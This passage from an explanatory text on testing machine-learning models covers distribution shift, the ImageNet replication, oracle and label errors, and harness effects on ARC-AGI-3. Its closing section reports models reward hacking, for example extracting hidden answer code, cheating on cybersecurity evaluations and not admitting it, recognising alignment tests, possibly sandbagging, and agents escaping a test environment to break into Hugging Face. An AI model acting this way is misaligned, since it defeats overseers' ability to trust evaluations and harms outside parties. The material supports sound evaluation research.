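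Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because the result depends heavily on relatively few films. With 400 portable films in the test, the standard error grows from 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. With only four, it would be about 6 points. With none, the formula would require dividing by zero, and no calculation could supply the missing information. The developers would know only that the accuracy at the second hospital lies between 71% (if the classifier misreads every portable film) and 98% (if it misreads none).

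Reweighting also fails after a concept shift because it keeps the old labels. If the second hospital counts mild cases as pneumonia, the weighted score still treats "clear" as the correct answer for them. The developers could keep their films but would need a radiologist to relabel them by the new standard.

The calculation also assumes that accuracy within each group stays the same, but the second hospital's portable machines may be older than the first's, and their films harder to read. Finally, the tester has to know which group each example belongs to. This is easy in the X-ray example, because someone can look up the machine. When the grouping depends on a noisy measurement, the noise can bias the result, as happened in a well-known attempt to rebuild a test set.

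### ImageNet, tested again

For almost ten years, researchers had compared image classifiers on the same test photographs from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for both, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they collected photographs from the image-hosting site Flickr, uploaded in about the same years as the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then looked at grids of 48 photographs and selected the ones that showed a given class, such as goldfish. The share of workers who select a photograph is its *selection frequency*.

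The researchers wanted the new photographs to be as easy to recognise as the old ones. They therefore mixed original photographs into the grids, measured their selection frequencies, and drew new photographs with the same distribution of frequencies. If 40% of the original goldfish photographs had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones came from that range.

Every model did worse on the new photographs. On ImageNet the drop was 11 to 14 percentage points, and the most accurate model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. On CIFAR-10 the drops ranged from 3 to 15 points. To look for the cause, Recht and colleagues split the difference between the error rates on the old test set $S$ and the new one $S'$ into three parts, where $\mathcal{D}$ and $\mathcal{D}'$ are the distributions behind them:

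$$L_S-L_{S'}=\underbrace{(L_S-L_{\mathcal{D}})}_{\text{adaptation}}+\underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}}-L_{\mathcal{D}'})}_{\text{shift}}+\underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}'}-L_{S'})}_{\text{chance}}$$

With 10,000 new photographs, chance accounts for about one point of the drop in accuracy at most. Adaptation to the old ImageNet test, the usual explanation, does not fit the results. Developers had tuned their models on the same test photographs for years, so part of the progress might have applied only to those photographs. If so, the latest models should have lost the most accuracy, but they lost slightly less than older ones. Each additional point on the old test went with 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. The remaining explanation was a shift in the data, and the researchers suspected small differences in how people had chosen the photographs.

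To see how much such choices matter, they drew two more test sets from the same Flickr photographs by other rules.

| Rule for choosing photographs | Mean selection frequency | Mean change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same frequencies as the original set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The original photographs had a mean frequency of 0.71. By this measure the matched set was, if anything, slightly easier than the original, yet accuracy was almost 12 points lower on it. Recht and colleagues concluded that the models could not generalise to slightly "harder" images and were unreliable even in the benign conditions of a careful replication.

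### The reanalysis

A year later, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the two sets were not equally easy. About ten workers had judged each photograph, so its measured frequency was only a rough estimate of its true frequency, the share of workers who would select it if very many looked. Such errors average out over many measurements of one photograph, but not when someone uses the measurements to choose photographs from a different collection.

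A small calculation shows why. Suppose there are only two kinds of photograph, clear ones that 90% of workers would select and murky ones that 50% would select. Clear photographs make up 80% of the original set, which its makers had already filtered for quality, but only 20% of the unfiltered Flickr collection. Now take a photograph that 7 of 10 workers selected. This result has a probability of 5.7% for a clear photograph and 11.7% for a murky one. If the photograph comes from the original set, the probability that it is clear is

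$$\frac{0.8\times0.057}{0.8\times0.057+0.2\times0.117}\approx 66\%$$

If it comes from Flickr, the same formula with the shares swapped gives 11%. A researcher who replaces an original photograph with a Flickr photograph that has the same 7 out of 10 will therefore usually end up with a harder one.

In a simplified model, Engstrom and colleagues show that the new set is a mixture. If $n$ workers judge each photograph, a share $n/(n+c)$ of the set has the intended distribution of true frequencies, and the rest has the distribution of unfiltered Flickr photographs. The constant $c$ depends on how the true frequencies are spread. In their illustration $c=4$, so with ten workers about 29% of the set is effectively unfiltered. Adding workers reduces this share but never brings it to zero.

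The researchers then asked 40 workers about each photograph. The mean selection frequency was now 85.2% for the original photographs and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new set was almost 5 points behind, not 2 points ahead as it had seemed. Both figures are higher than in 2019, probably because the researchers paid more and admitted only workers with a good record. They therefore also checked the noise explanation on the 2019 data. When they matched photographs using five workers' judgements instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as one would expect if noise causes it.

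The researchers reweighted the new photographs to match the selection frequencies of the old ones, to see how much of the drop would remain if both sets were equally easy. Reweighting with the 40-worker measurements reduced the drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Those measurements are still noisy, so they corrected for the noise in two ways. A standard correction, which extrapolates from the effect of leaving out one worker at a time, brought the drop to 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true frequencies brought it to 3.6, with a margin of 1.5. They attribute about 8 of the nearly 12 points to how the photographs were selected.

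The drop in accuracy looked in 2019 like evidence of how badly the models generalise, but by 2020 most of it was evidence of how the new test set had been built, even though the models' answers had not changed. Recht and colleagues already suspected the selection of photographs, but they wrongly assumed that their matching had made the two sets equally easy. They could not have found the error from their own measurements, because a photograph chosen for its high reading will still have that reading when the same data are checked again, so finding the error takes new judgements from other workers.

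The reanalysis still leaves some signs of weakness in the models. Both teams agree that accuracy falls on photographs that fewer people select, and it is 14 points lower under the matched selection rule than under the strictest one. For CIFAR-10, which the reanalysis does not cover, Recht and colleagues found that people did about equally well on the old images and on the new images that were hardest for models. The remaining 3.6 points on ImageNet may come from a shift in the data, from adaptation to the old test, or from differences between workers that the correction ignored. The correction also weakens the argument against adaptation. With it, each extra point of accuracy on the old test goes with 1.01 extra points on the new one, give or take 0.09, so the latest models no longer clearly lose less accuracy than older ones.

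Researchers still report drops of this size for newer kinds of model. In *OODBench* (2026), LLaVA-NeXT-8B, a small open model that answers questions about images, scored 89.9% on familiar data and about 74% on two sets outside its training distribution, where guessing would score 50%. The share of positive cases it recognised fell from 93% to about 60%, but its positive answers were still mostly correct. This suggests that the model misses unfamiliar cases rather than guessing. The ImageNet episode is a reason to check how the researchers chose the unfamiliar images before attributing the 16-point drop to the model.

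### The best model on average

The ImageNet results support the rule that the best model on the old test is also the best on the new one. If models' accuracies on old and new data lie close to a straight line, a developer can choose a model by its held-out score even when the data will shift. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) extends this to predicting accuracy on new data that has no labels. It uses the rate at which two models *agree*, or give the same answer to the same input. When the rates of agreement on old and new data lie on a line, the accuracies tend to lie on nearly the same line. The developer can therefore fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to estimate a model's accuracy on the new data from its accuracy on the old.

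A model can be more accurate than another on average and still be less accurate for some groups of patients. Suppose model A classifies 96% of one group of X-ray films correctly and 60% of another, while model B classifies 88% and 70% correctly. If the second group makes up 30% of the films, A is more accurate on average, with 85% against 83%, but less accurate for the patients in that group.

Researchers at MIT looked for such groups in a study presented in December 2025 at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. According to *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, a report from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, they trained thousands of models on data from one setting and ranked them by accuracy in that setting. Their algorithm, OODSelect, then searched data from a second setting for examples that the top models got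 wrong. The researchers excluded examples that were simply difficult, so that the rest would point to false cues. The model that was best on average could be the worst on 6% to 75% of the new data. The study covered chest X-rays, cancer tissue images, hate speech and other data. Chest X-ray models that were better at diagnosis overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest cavity.

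The likely cause is a shortcut like those described earlier, such as a marking on one hospital's films that correlates with a disease. A model that relies more on the marking scores higher at that hospital but lower on patients elsewhere who have the disease without the marking.

A model can outperform a rival on average but do worse for 75% of patients only if its lead among the other 25% is more than three times its deficit among the 75%. The deficit for most patients may therefore be small. OODSelect is also designed to find reversals, and among thousands of films a few will show one by chance, so a hospital that finds such a group should confirm it on new films. MIT EECS suggests using these groups to improve the model for its particular setting, which makes a confirmed group more useful than an average.

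### Which new films to label

Suppose the second hospital has thousands of unlabelled films and a radiologist with time to label 200. Which films to label depends on the purpose. If the radiologist labels the ones the classifier is least certain about, perhaps 90 of the classifier's 200 answers turn out to be wrong. This is an efficient way to collect failures, but 45% would be a useless estimate of the error rate across all the films.

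Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 15 ways of choosing inputs, including random choice, for three purposes: finding failures, estimating accuracy and collecting examples for retraining. They tested 1,640 combinations, using digits, film reviews, Android apps and driving scenes, with limits of 50 to 200 labels. Methods that choose varied inputs estimated accuracy better than the methods designed for estimating it. Other methods also chose retraining examples better than those designed for that purpose. The kind of shift made no clear difference to how well a method worked, which helps testers because they seldom know beforehand which kind to expect.

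Retraining the malware detector on the chosen examples sometimes lowered its accuracy, by 1 to 5 points on average on test sets that mixed apps from 2017 with apps from 2018 or 2019.

The study also tried to count the causes of wrong answers by grouping similar misclassified inputs into clusters and treating each cluster as one fault. To check this, the researchers retrained a model on 85% of a cluster, then tested it on the rest of that cluster and on other clusters. For digits, accuracy rose by 67 points on the rest of the same cluster and by 21 points on the others. The researchers conclude that each cluster represents a distinct fault. The gap between the two gains partly supports this, but the 21-point gain on other clusters suggests that their causes overlap. The check covered three clusters per collection, and all the models were small, with fewer than 20 million parameters.

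### Wrong answers outside the intended domain

The films from the portable machine are unusual, but they are still chest X-rays. If a technician sends the classifier an X-ray of a hand, it will still output "pneumonia" or "clear", and both are wrong. Whether this counts as a failure matters for research on testing, because programs that generate tests automatically produce many inputs that the system may not have been meant to handle.

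Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, checked the output of three such generators, including DeepXplore, on classifiers of handwritten digits and house numbers. They used a second network, trained on the same images as the classifier, to estimate how typical each generated image was of the training data, and counted images below a threshold as invalid. On average, 42% of the images were invalid, and one generator produced only invalid images. Invalid images also raised neuron coverage. In one small network, DeepXplore's valid images covered 69% of the neurons, while its valid and invalid images together covered 81%.

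*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) defines validity differently. An input is valid if a human expert can confidently give it a label from the intended domain, so a photograph of a car is not a valid input for an animal classifier. Riccio and Tonella ran five generators on three image tasks, and 220 people and two automatic checks, one of them Dola's, judged the results. The automatic checks accepted 84% of the images and agreed with people in 78% of cases.

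The checks rejected some images that people could read and accepted others that people found meaningless. Two people could read 75 of the digits that DeepXplore had made, but Dola and colleagues' check rejected 65 of these, apparently because the generator had put faint noise on a background that is always black in the training data. The 42% may therefore be too high by human standards. On ImageNet, both checks accepted every image from the generator Sinvad, but among the images that people agreed on, they judged 40% meaningless.

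Riccio and Tonella also found a worse problem, which is that valid test images can have the wrong label. A generator starts from an image with a known label, alters it until the classifier changes its answer, and assumes that the correct label has stayed the same. Only 38% of the valid house-number images had kept their label. When Sinvad started from fives, people could read 90% of its images as digits but saw a five in only 9% of those. If the classifier answers "1" for an image that people also see as a 1, the test counts a correct answer as a failure.

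One position is that wrong answers to inputs outside the domain are not failures. A system fails when it does not meet a requirement, and the requirement for the classifier concerns chest X-rays. Neither of its two labels is correct for an X-ray of a hand, so no answer could have met the requirement. On this view, invalid tests waste the time of developers who have to sort through them, and inflate coverage without testing the intended task. Riccio and Tonella add that images with altered pixels rarely occur in practice unless a camera malfunctions, and that generators of such images are more relevant to security than to ordinary testing.

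The opposite position starts from ordinary software, which is expected to reject bad input. A square root function should report an error when it receives a negative number, and if it returns an ordinary number instead, the tester has found a fault. Dola and colleagues describe the specification of a conventional component this way, with a special output $e$ for invalid inputs. Most networks have no such output. A defender of this view would call this a design defect and say that a hospital where hand X-rays occasionally end up in the wrong folder has good reason to complain about it.

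The two positions conflict less once it is clear which part of the system is supposed to reject unsuitable images. If the hospital's software is supposed to filter out everything except chest films, a pneumonia diagnosis from a film of a hand is a system failure caused by a faulty or missing filter. It is not evidence that the classifier performs badly on chest films, and it does not belong in the count of 220.

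The same reasoning does not justify dismissing errors on the portable films, which a radiologist can read without difficulty. An automatic check that compares inputs with the training data might still reject these films as untypical. A tester who relied on that check would discard the films that could have revealed the shift before the second hospital installed the classifier.

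## Failures caused by the test

The second hospital counted 220 errors because its radiologists disagreed with the classifier on 220 films. The radiologists were the oracle in that count, and some of the disagreements may have been their own mistakes, which retraining the classifier would not fix. A test can also cause failures through its *harness*, the software around the model that supplies the inputs, memory, tools and limits. If the hospital's software shrinks each film until faint shadows disappear, the classifier will miss them however well the developers trained it.

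### Programs without a practical oracle

Elaine Weyuker pointed out in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) that theories of testing usually assumed the tester had an oracle, a way to decide whether an output is right. She called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it or if checking its output is too difficult in practice. People write some programs, such as a simulation of a new aircraft wing, because nobody knows the answer. Other programs produce more output than anyone could check.

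One remedy is a *pseudo-oracle*, a second program written independently for the same task. If the two programs disagree, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both programmers may have misread the specification in the same way. A second classifier trained on the same 90,000 X-ray films would make a poor pseudo-oracle, because it would have learned from the same wrong labels. Testers can also use simple inputs with known answers, but a program that handles those may still fail on difficult ones.

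### Checking a relation instead of an answer

*Metamorphic testing*, which Tsong Yueh Chen and two colleagues proposed in 1998, checks a relation that must hold between several outputs. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 37° still knows that it equals the sine of 143°. If a program returns 0.6018 for one and 0.6081 for the other, it has failed, though the tester can't yet tell which number is wrong.

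For the X-ray classifier, suppose that many films carry a small marking in one corner, outside the patient's body. Let $m(x)$ be the film $x$ with that corner blacked out. This changes nothing in the lungs, so the correct label stays the same, and the classifier $h$ should satisfy

$$h(m(x))=h(x)$$

The second hospital runs 1,000 unlabelled films through the classifier, with and without the marking, and the answer changes on 150 of them. Each of these films has one correct label and the classifier has given it both possible labels, so exactly one answer in each pair is wrong. If $e$ and $e'$ are the error rates on the original and the altered films, then

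$$e+e'\ge 0.15$$

Without asking a radiologist to read any films, the hospital has therefore learned that at least one of the two rates is 7.5% or more, which is worse than the 5% from the held-out test.

The black rectangles could have caused all the errors on the altered films, since the classifier may never have been trained on images containing one. To check this, the tester can black out a patch of the same size in a corner with no marking. If that changes only five answers, the classifier was probably using the marking as a shortcut.

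A metamorphic test can reveal some failures but can't show that a classifier's answers are right, because a classifier that answers "clear" for every film satisfies the relation being tested. The relation itself may also be false, as it often was for the altered house-number images that Riccio and Tonella examined.

### Rejecting correct work and accepting wrong work

*The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* takes two terms from decision theory for the errors of an oracle. In a *false alarm*, the oracle rejects correct work. In a *miss*, it accepts wrong work. Let $p$ be the share of tasks that a model really solves, $a$ the share of correct solutions that the oracle rejects, and $b$ the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. The model's score is then

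$$s=p(1-a)+(1-p)b$$

The table compares an oracle that rejects 10% of correct work but never accepts wrong work with one that does the reverse.

| Tasks really solved | Score with 10% false alarms | Score with 10% misses | Share of recorded failures that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 28% | 2% |
| 50% | 45% | 55% | 9% |
| 90% | 81% | 91% | 47% |
| 99% | 89.1% | 99.1% | 91% |

The last column shows the results for the oracle with false alarms. Misses inflate the scores of weak models, which produce more wrong work for the oracle to accept, but hardly affect strong ones. False alarms do little to a weak model's score but take almost 10 points from a nearly perfect one. Scores on a test with these false alarms would level off below 90%, and someone who trusted the oracle might conclude that the models had reached a limit.

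If an answer key mislabels a film, the test records a failure when the classifier is right and misses one when the classifier is wrong. Suppose the key is wrong for 500 of 10,000 films, and a classifier is right about 97% of films, both where the key is correct and where it is wrong. The classifier makes 285 errors on the 9,500 films with correct labels. On the other 500, it gives 485 correct answers, which the test counts as failures. The test therefore records 770 failures and a score of 92.3%, and 63% of those failures are caused by errors in the key.

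With two labels and independent errors, most of the recorded failures are caused by errors in the key whenever the classifier is more accurate than the key. The calculation changes if the classifier has learned the key's mistakes, for example because the same radiologists labelled the training films. In the extreme case, all 300 of the classifier's errors match errors in the key. The test then records only 200 failures and a score of 98%, one point above the classifier's true accuracy.

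### Audits of well-known tests

For *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller looked for such errors in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. An algorithm flagged examples whose labels a trained model confidently contradicted, and crowd workers confirmed 51% of these suspected errors. The researchers estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, and at least 6% in ImageNet's validation set. These are lower bounds, because nobody checked the examples that the algorithm had not flagged, which would include any errors the models had learned to repeat.

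Programming benchmarks usually use unit tests to decide whether a model's code is correct. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from open-source software projects, the model receives a description of a problem and edits the project's code. It passes if unit tests that it has not seen succeed. OpenAI paid software developers to screen these tasks in 2024, but in February 2026 it audited 138 of them, chosen because models often failed them, and reported flawed tests in at least 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required one particular implementation, such as a function name that the description did not give. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description did not ask for.

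The 59.4% amounts to 82 tasks. If the remaining 362 had no flaws, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 16.4%. The rate should be higher among the audited tasks, because models tend to fail tasks whose tests reject correct solutions. The audit could also find few tests that accept wrong solutions, because models pass those tasks. OpenAI sells models that this benchmark ranks, so it has an interest in blaming the tests for failures. But other people can verify defects such as a test that requires an unmentioned function name.

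*UTBoost* (2025), by Boxi Yu and other academics, audited solutions that had already passed SWE-bench's tests. It ran them against additional tests written by a language model and found 345 wrong solutions that the original tests had accepted. Correcting these results affected 24.4% of the entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. This audit has the opposite limitation, because it can't find correct solutions that the original tests rejected.

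An agent can even pass a test by doing nothing. τ-bench tests customer service agents that can look up and change bookings in a database. When a customer asks for something the airline's rules forbid, the correct outcome is an unchanged database. The scoring program checks the database, so an agent that returns an empty reply passes. Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues reported in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) that a do-nothing agent succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks. They were looking for defects in popular benchmarks, so the figure doesn't show how common such defects are.

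Test makers can guard against this by running an agent that should fail. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that makes puzzle benchmarks, describes such a check in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Its programs played the games at random for up to a million steps, and random play was not supposed to beat any level after the introductory one. The foundation also had people try the games, which guards against levels that nobody can solve.

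An answer key is harder to check when few people can solve the problems. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems maintained by the research institute Epoch AI. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Epoch AI was auditing its own test, and the figure includes only the errors it found. Because the 42% is a share of the whole collection, it is more comparable to the 16.4% for SWE-bench Verified than to the 59.4%, though the errors may be of different kinds.

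A correct key also stops being useful if the answers get into the training data. OpenAI's audit found that leading models had seen some of the SWE-bench Verified problems in training. A model that has seen a project's own repair may supply a function name that the problem doesn't mention, and so pass a flawed test that an equally good programmer who had not seen it would fail. *ARC-AGI-3* reports a sign of the same problem with the foundation's older puzzles, which use numbers in a grid to stand for colours. The prompt given to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colour code, but the model's written reasoning used the right colours for 3 and 6. The foundation takes this as strong evidence that its puzzles were well represented in the training data. It does not prove that the model had memorised the private ones.

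### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games on a 64 by 64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. About 500 members of the public took part in the trials, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. People can solve every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates the average tester's score at 48%.

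OpenAI published that analysis in July because its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes with them, but it had to work out the game again each time. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI reran the public games, keeping the reasoning and using *compaction*, which summarises a long record instead of cutting it off. The score on these games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

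François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that every customer can use. He conceded that this may make comparisons between companies less equal, but thought it acceptable if testers report the settings and costs. The article's own comparison, 38.3% for Sol against 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, is unequal because the two figures come from different harnesses and different sets of games.

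When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize ran it on the same semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort, among them:

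| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two figures that most people quote, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best scores in their columns, but they come from different levels of effort. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to more than 80 at low effort. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so the small differences within the right-hand column mean little, but the gap between the columns appears at every level of effort.

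The score of 62.7% can be defended as the model's result because the Standard harness is the same for everyone and leaves the work to the model. The games contain all the information a player needs, and deciding what to write down is part of playing them. ARC Prize believes that a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. A harness can also contain a good deal of its builders' intelligence. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game with a harness built for it by hand, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. If such scores counted, the leaderboard would partly measure the skill of the harness builders.

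This last argument has less force against the Provider Adapter, whose features were not made for these games. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning from one step to the next, and its own products run them that way, so the 99.9% describes the model as people mostly use it. The human testers could also remember their plans between moves, though they had no scratch pad, so neither harness matches their situation exactly. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* objects that rival developers have no access to the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that OpenAI has documented the features the adapter uses and that any developer can call them. Both can be true, since a customer can use those features with OpenAI's models, while a rival would have to build its own for a different model. TNW itself regards the 99.9% as the score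 of an assembled system, not of the model on sale.

A score always measures a model and a harness together, so the right score to use depends on the claim. For comparing the two models, Astra scores 62.7% with the Standard harness and its predecessor scores 7.8%. Many reports, including TNW's by its own admission, instead compare that 7.8% with the 99.9% Astra scores with a new harness, which credits the new model with the effect of the harness. The 99.9% is more useful to a company that wants to know how Astra will perform in software that keeps its reasoning.

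Astra's failures on the Standard harness are poor evidence that it can't work out the rules of unfamiliar games, because the same model worked out nearly all of them when it could keep its reasoning. The failures show that its notes were often an inadequate substitute for that reasoning. This would matter to a developer whose software keeps only the notes, and the 99.9% result would not reflect it.

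Later scores are harder to interpret. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The list does not show which harness was used, and the same column includes scores from different harnesses. GPT-6's 99.95% comes from the Provider Adapter, and GPT-5.6's 7.78% comes from the Standard harness. The column therefore does not show how much of the rise since July came from better models.

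## Systems that react to being tested or scored

The X-ray classifier reads a film the same way whether the film comes from the held-out test set or from a patient who arrived this morning. Nothing in the pixels shows which it is. Testers ordinarily rely on this without mentioning it. If $x$ is an input and $y$ the output, they assume that

$$P(y\mid x,\text{test})=P(y\mid x,\text{use})$$

Some diesel cars that Volkswagen sold before 2015 had software that recognised official emissions tests and fully ran the pollution controls only during those tests. Engineers wrote the software to do this, but current language models can behave differently during tests even when nobody has instructed them to.

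One way systems react to being scored is *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without accomplishing the intended task. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) traces it to the use of proxies. Developers train and judge models by proxies such as passing unit tests, which stands in for working code, and a model may learn to pass the tests without producing working code. The other way is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. This recognition distorts the result only if the model then acts differently.

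### Neither error nor overfitting

Suppose a language model has to write a list-sorting program that passes a set of unit tests. If the program mishandles repeated numbers and fails a test, the model has made a plain error that lowers its score. If the model met this very task in training, it may have overfitted to the benchmark, so that it reproduces a correct program but can't write one for a slightly different task. In a reward hack, the model finds the expected outputs and writes a program that prints them, so it passes without sorting anything. A model that recognises that it is being tested might write more careful code than it would for a customer.

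New tasks expose overfitting, because the model hasn't memorised solutions to them. They don't expose a model that looks up the expected outputs, since it can look up the new ones too. They also don't expose a model that recognises tests, if the new tasks look as artificial as the old ones.

Reward hacks resemble the shortcuts described earlier, such as relying on surgical ink to detect skin cancer, but a classifier has no representation of being scored. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* contrasts older systems, which found tricks by trial and error during training, with recent language models, which often reason about how they are scored and then choose actions that raise the score.

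Evaluation awareness can be seen as a distribution shift caused by the test itself. Test inputs contain signs that they are tests, such as an oddly tidy scenario, and inputs in deployment rarely do. Reweighting can't correct for this shift if every test input contains such signs, just as it couldn't correct for portable X-ray machines when the test set had no films from them.

### Three results for one model

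METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, encountered reward hacking when it tried to measure the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. This is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies, instead of solving the task as intended, as cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden code that detailed the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

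| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

In an invented example, a model attempts ten tasks of equal length. It solves three properly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three out of six) if the tester leaves out the four tasks with cheating. The horizon is the task length at which the success rate drops to 50%, so these ten tasks lie beyond the horizon if cheating counts as failure and within it if cheating counts as success.

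Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who needs the work done within the rules, but the model may also cheat on tasks it could have solved properly. Counting cheating as success assumes that the model could have solved every task it cheated on. Leaving out attempts that involved cheating assumes that the model cheats on tasks no harder than the rest. In this case, it also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

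METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post, though METR reports that their review did not change its conclusions.

### How often models cheat

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counted how often five models cheated in cybersecurity tasks, in 475 runs per model. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates as 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. These rates are lower bounds, because the language model that looked for cheating may have missed some. If the runs were independent, each rate has a standard error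 of about 1.5 points. The differences among the three OpenAI models could then be chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is too large to be chance.

Rogero argues that models increasingly cheat on tests and that more capable ones do it in more sophisticated ways. AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheats, and attributes the differences largely to training. More capable models could still cheat in more sophisticated ways without cheating more often. The rates also depend on the test. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate in METR's experience but only the second highest of the five models in AISI's, and METR suspects that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats.

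According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), models asked about their cheating named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. Their *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, did not reliably reveal the cheating either. Some models wrote hardly any reasoning for the step where they cheated.

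### How often models recognise a test

Researchers also usually look for evaluation awareness in the chain of thought, but they can question the model afterwards too. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports using both methods with Anthropic's Mythos 5, in simulated cybersecurity challenges that secretly tested its *alignment*, meaning whether it acts as intended and respects its limits. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. When asked afterwards about the purpose of the challenge, it named alignment testing in 45% of its answers. Neither figure measures how often it recognised the test while working, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down, and a question about the purpose can prompt a guess that the model might not otherwise have made.

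Anthropic also uses tools that read a model's internal activity. A second model scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that the readings link recognition of a test to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much recognition changed the models' behaviour, or in which direction. A model could recognise every test and still give trustworthy results if it behaved the same way when it did not recognise a test. cheema calls this *evaluation invariance*, and Anthropic asks for it in the published principles for its models.

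Recognising a test can distort the result in either direction. A model that takes its surroundings for a simulation may do things it would not do to real people, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. If it recognises that its conduct is being tested, it may hold back and appear safer than it is. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore track *simulation awareness* separately from recognition of an alignment test.

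A model might also *sandbag*, or temporarily lower its performance on purpose. According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic warns in its 2026 Risk Report that models could do this, for instance, to improve their chances of release or to reduce the monitoring they face. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities would then be no evidence that the model lacks them. The warning is not a measurement of how often models sandbag.

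Developers can try to build tests that models don't recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes test scenarios that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from records of real use. That study is from April, and newer models may be better at telling the two apart. A December news summary, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), recommends realistic data and tool responses, because models can recognise a test by its inconsistencies.

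### The OpenAI agents in July

In July 2026, agents in an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI said that the agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an undisclosed model, had exploited weaknesses in the environment and retrieved benchmark answers in an unintended way, and that the models had become focused on solving the test.

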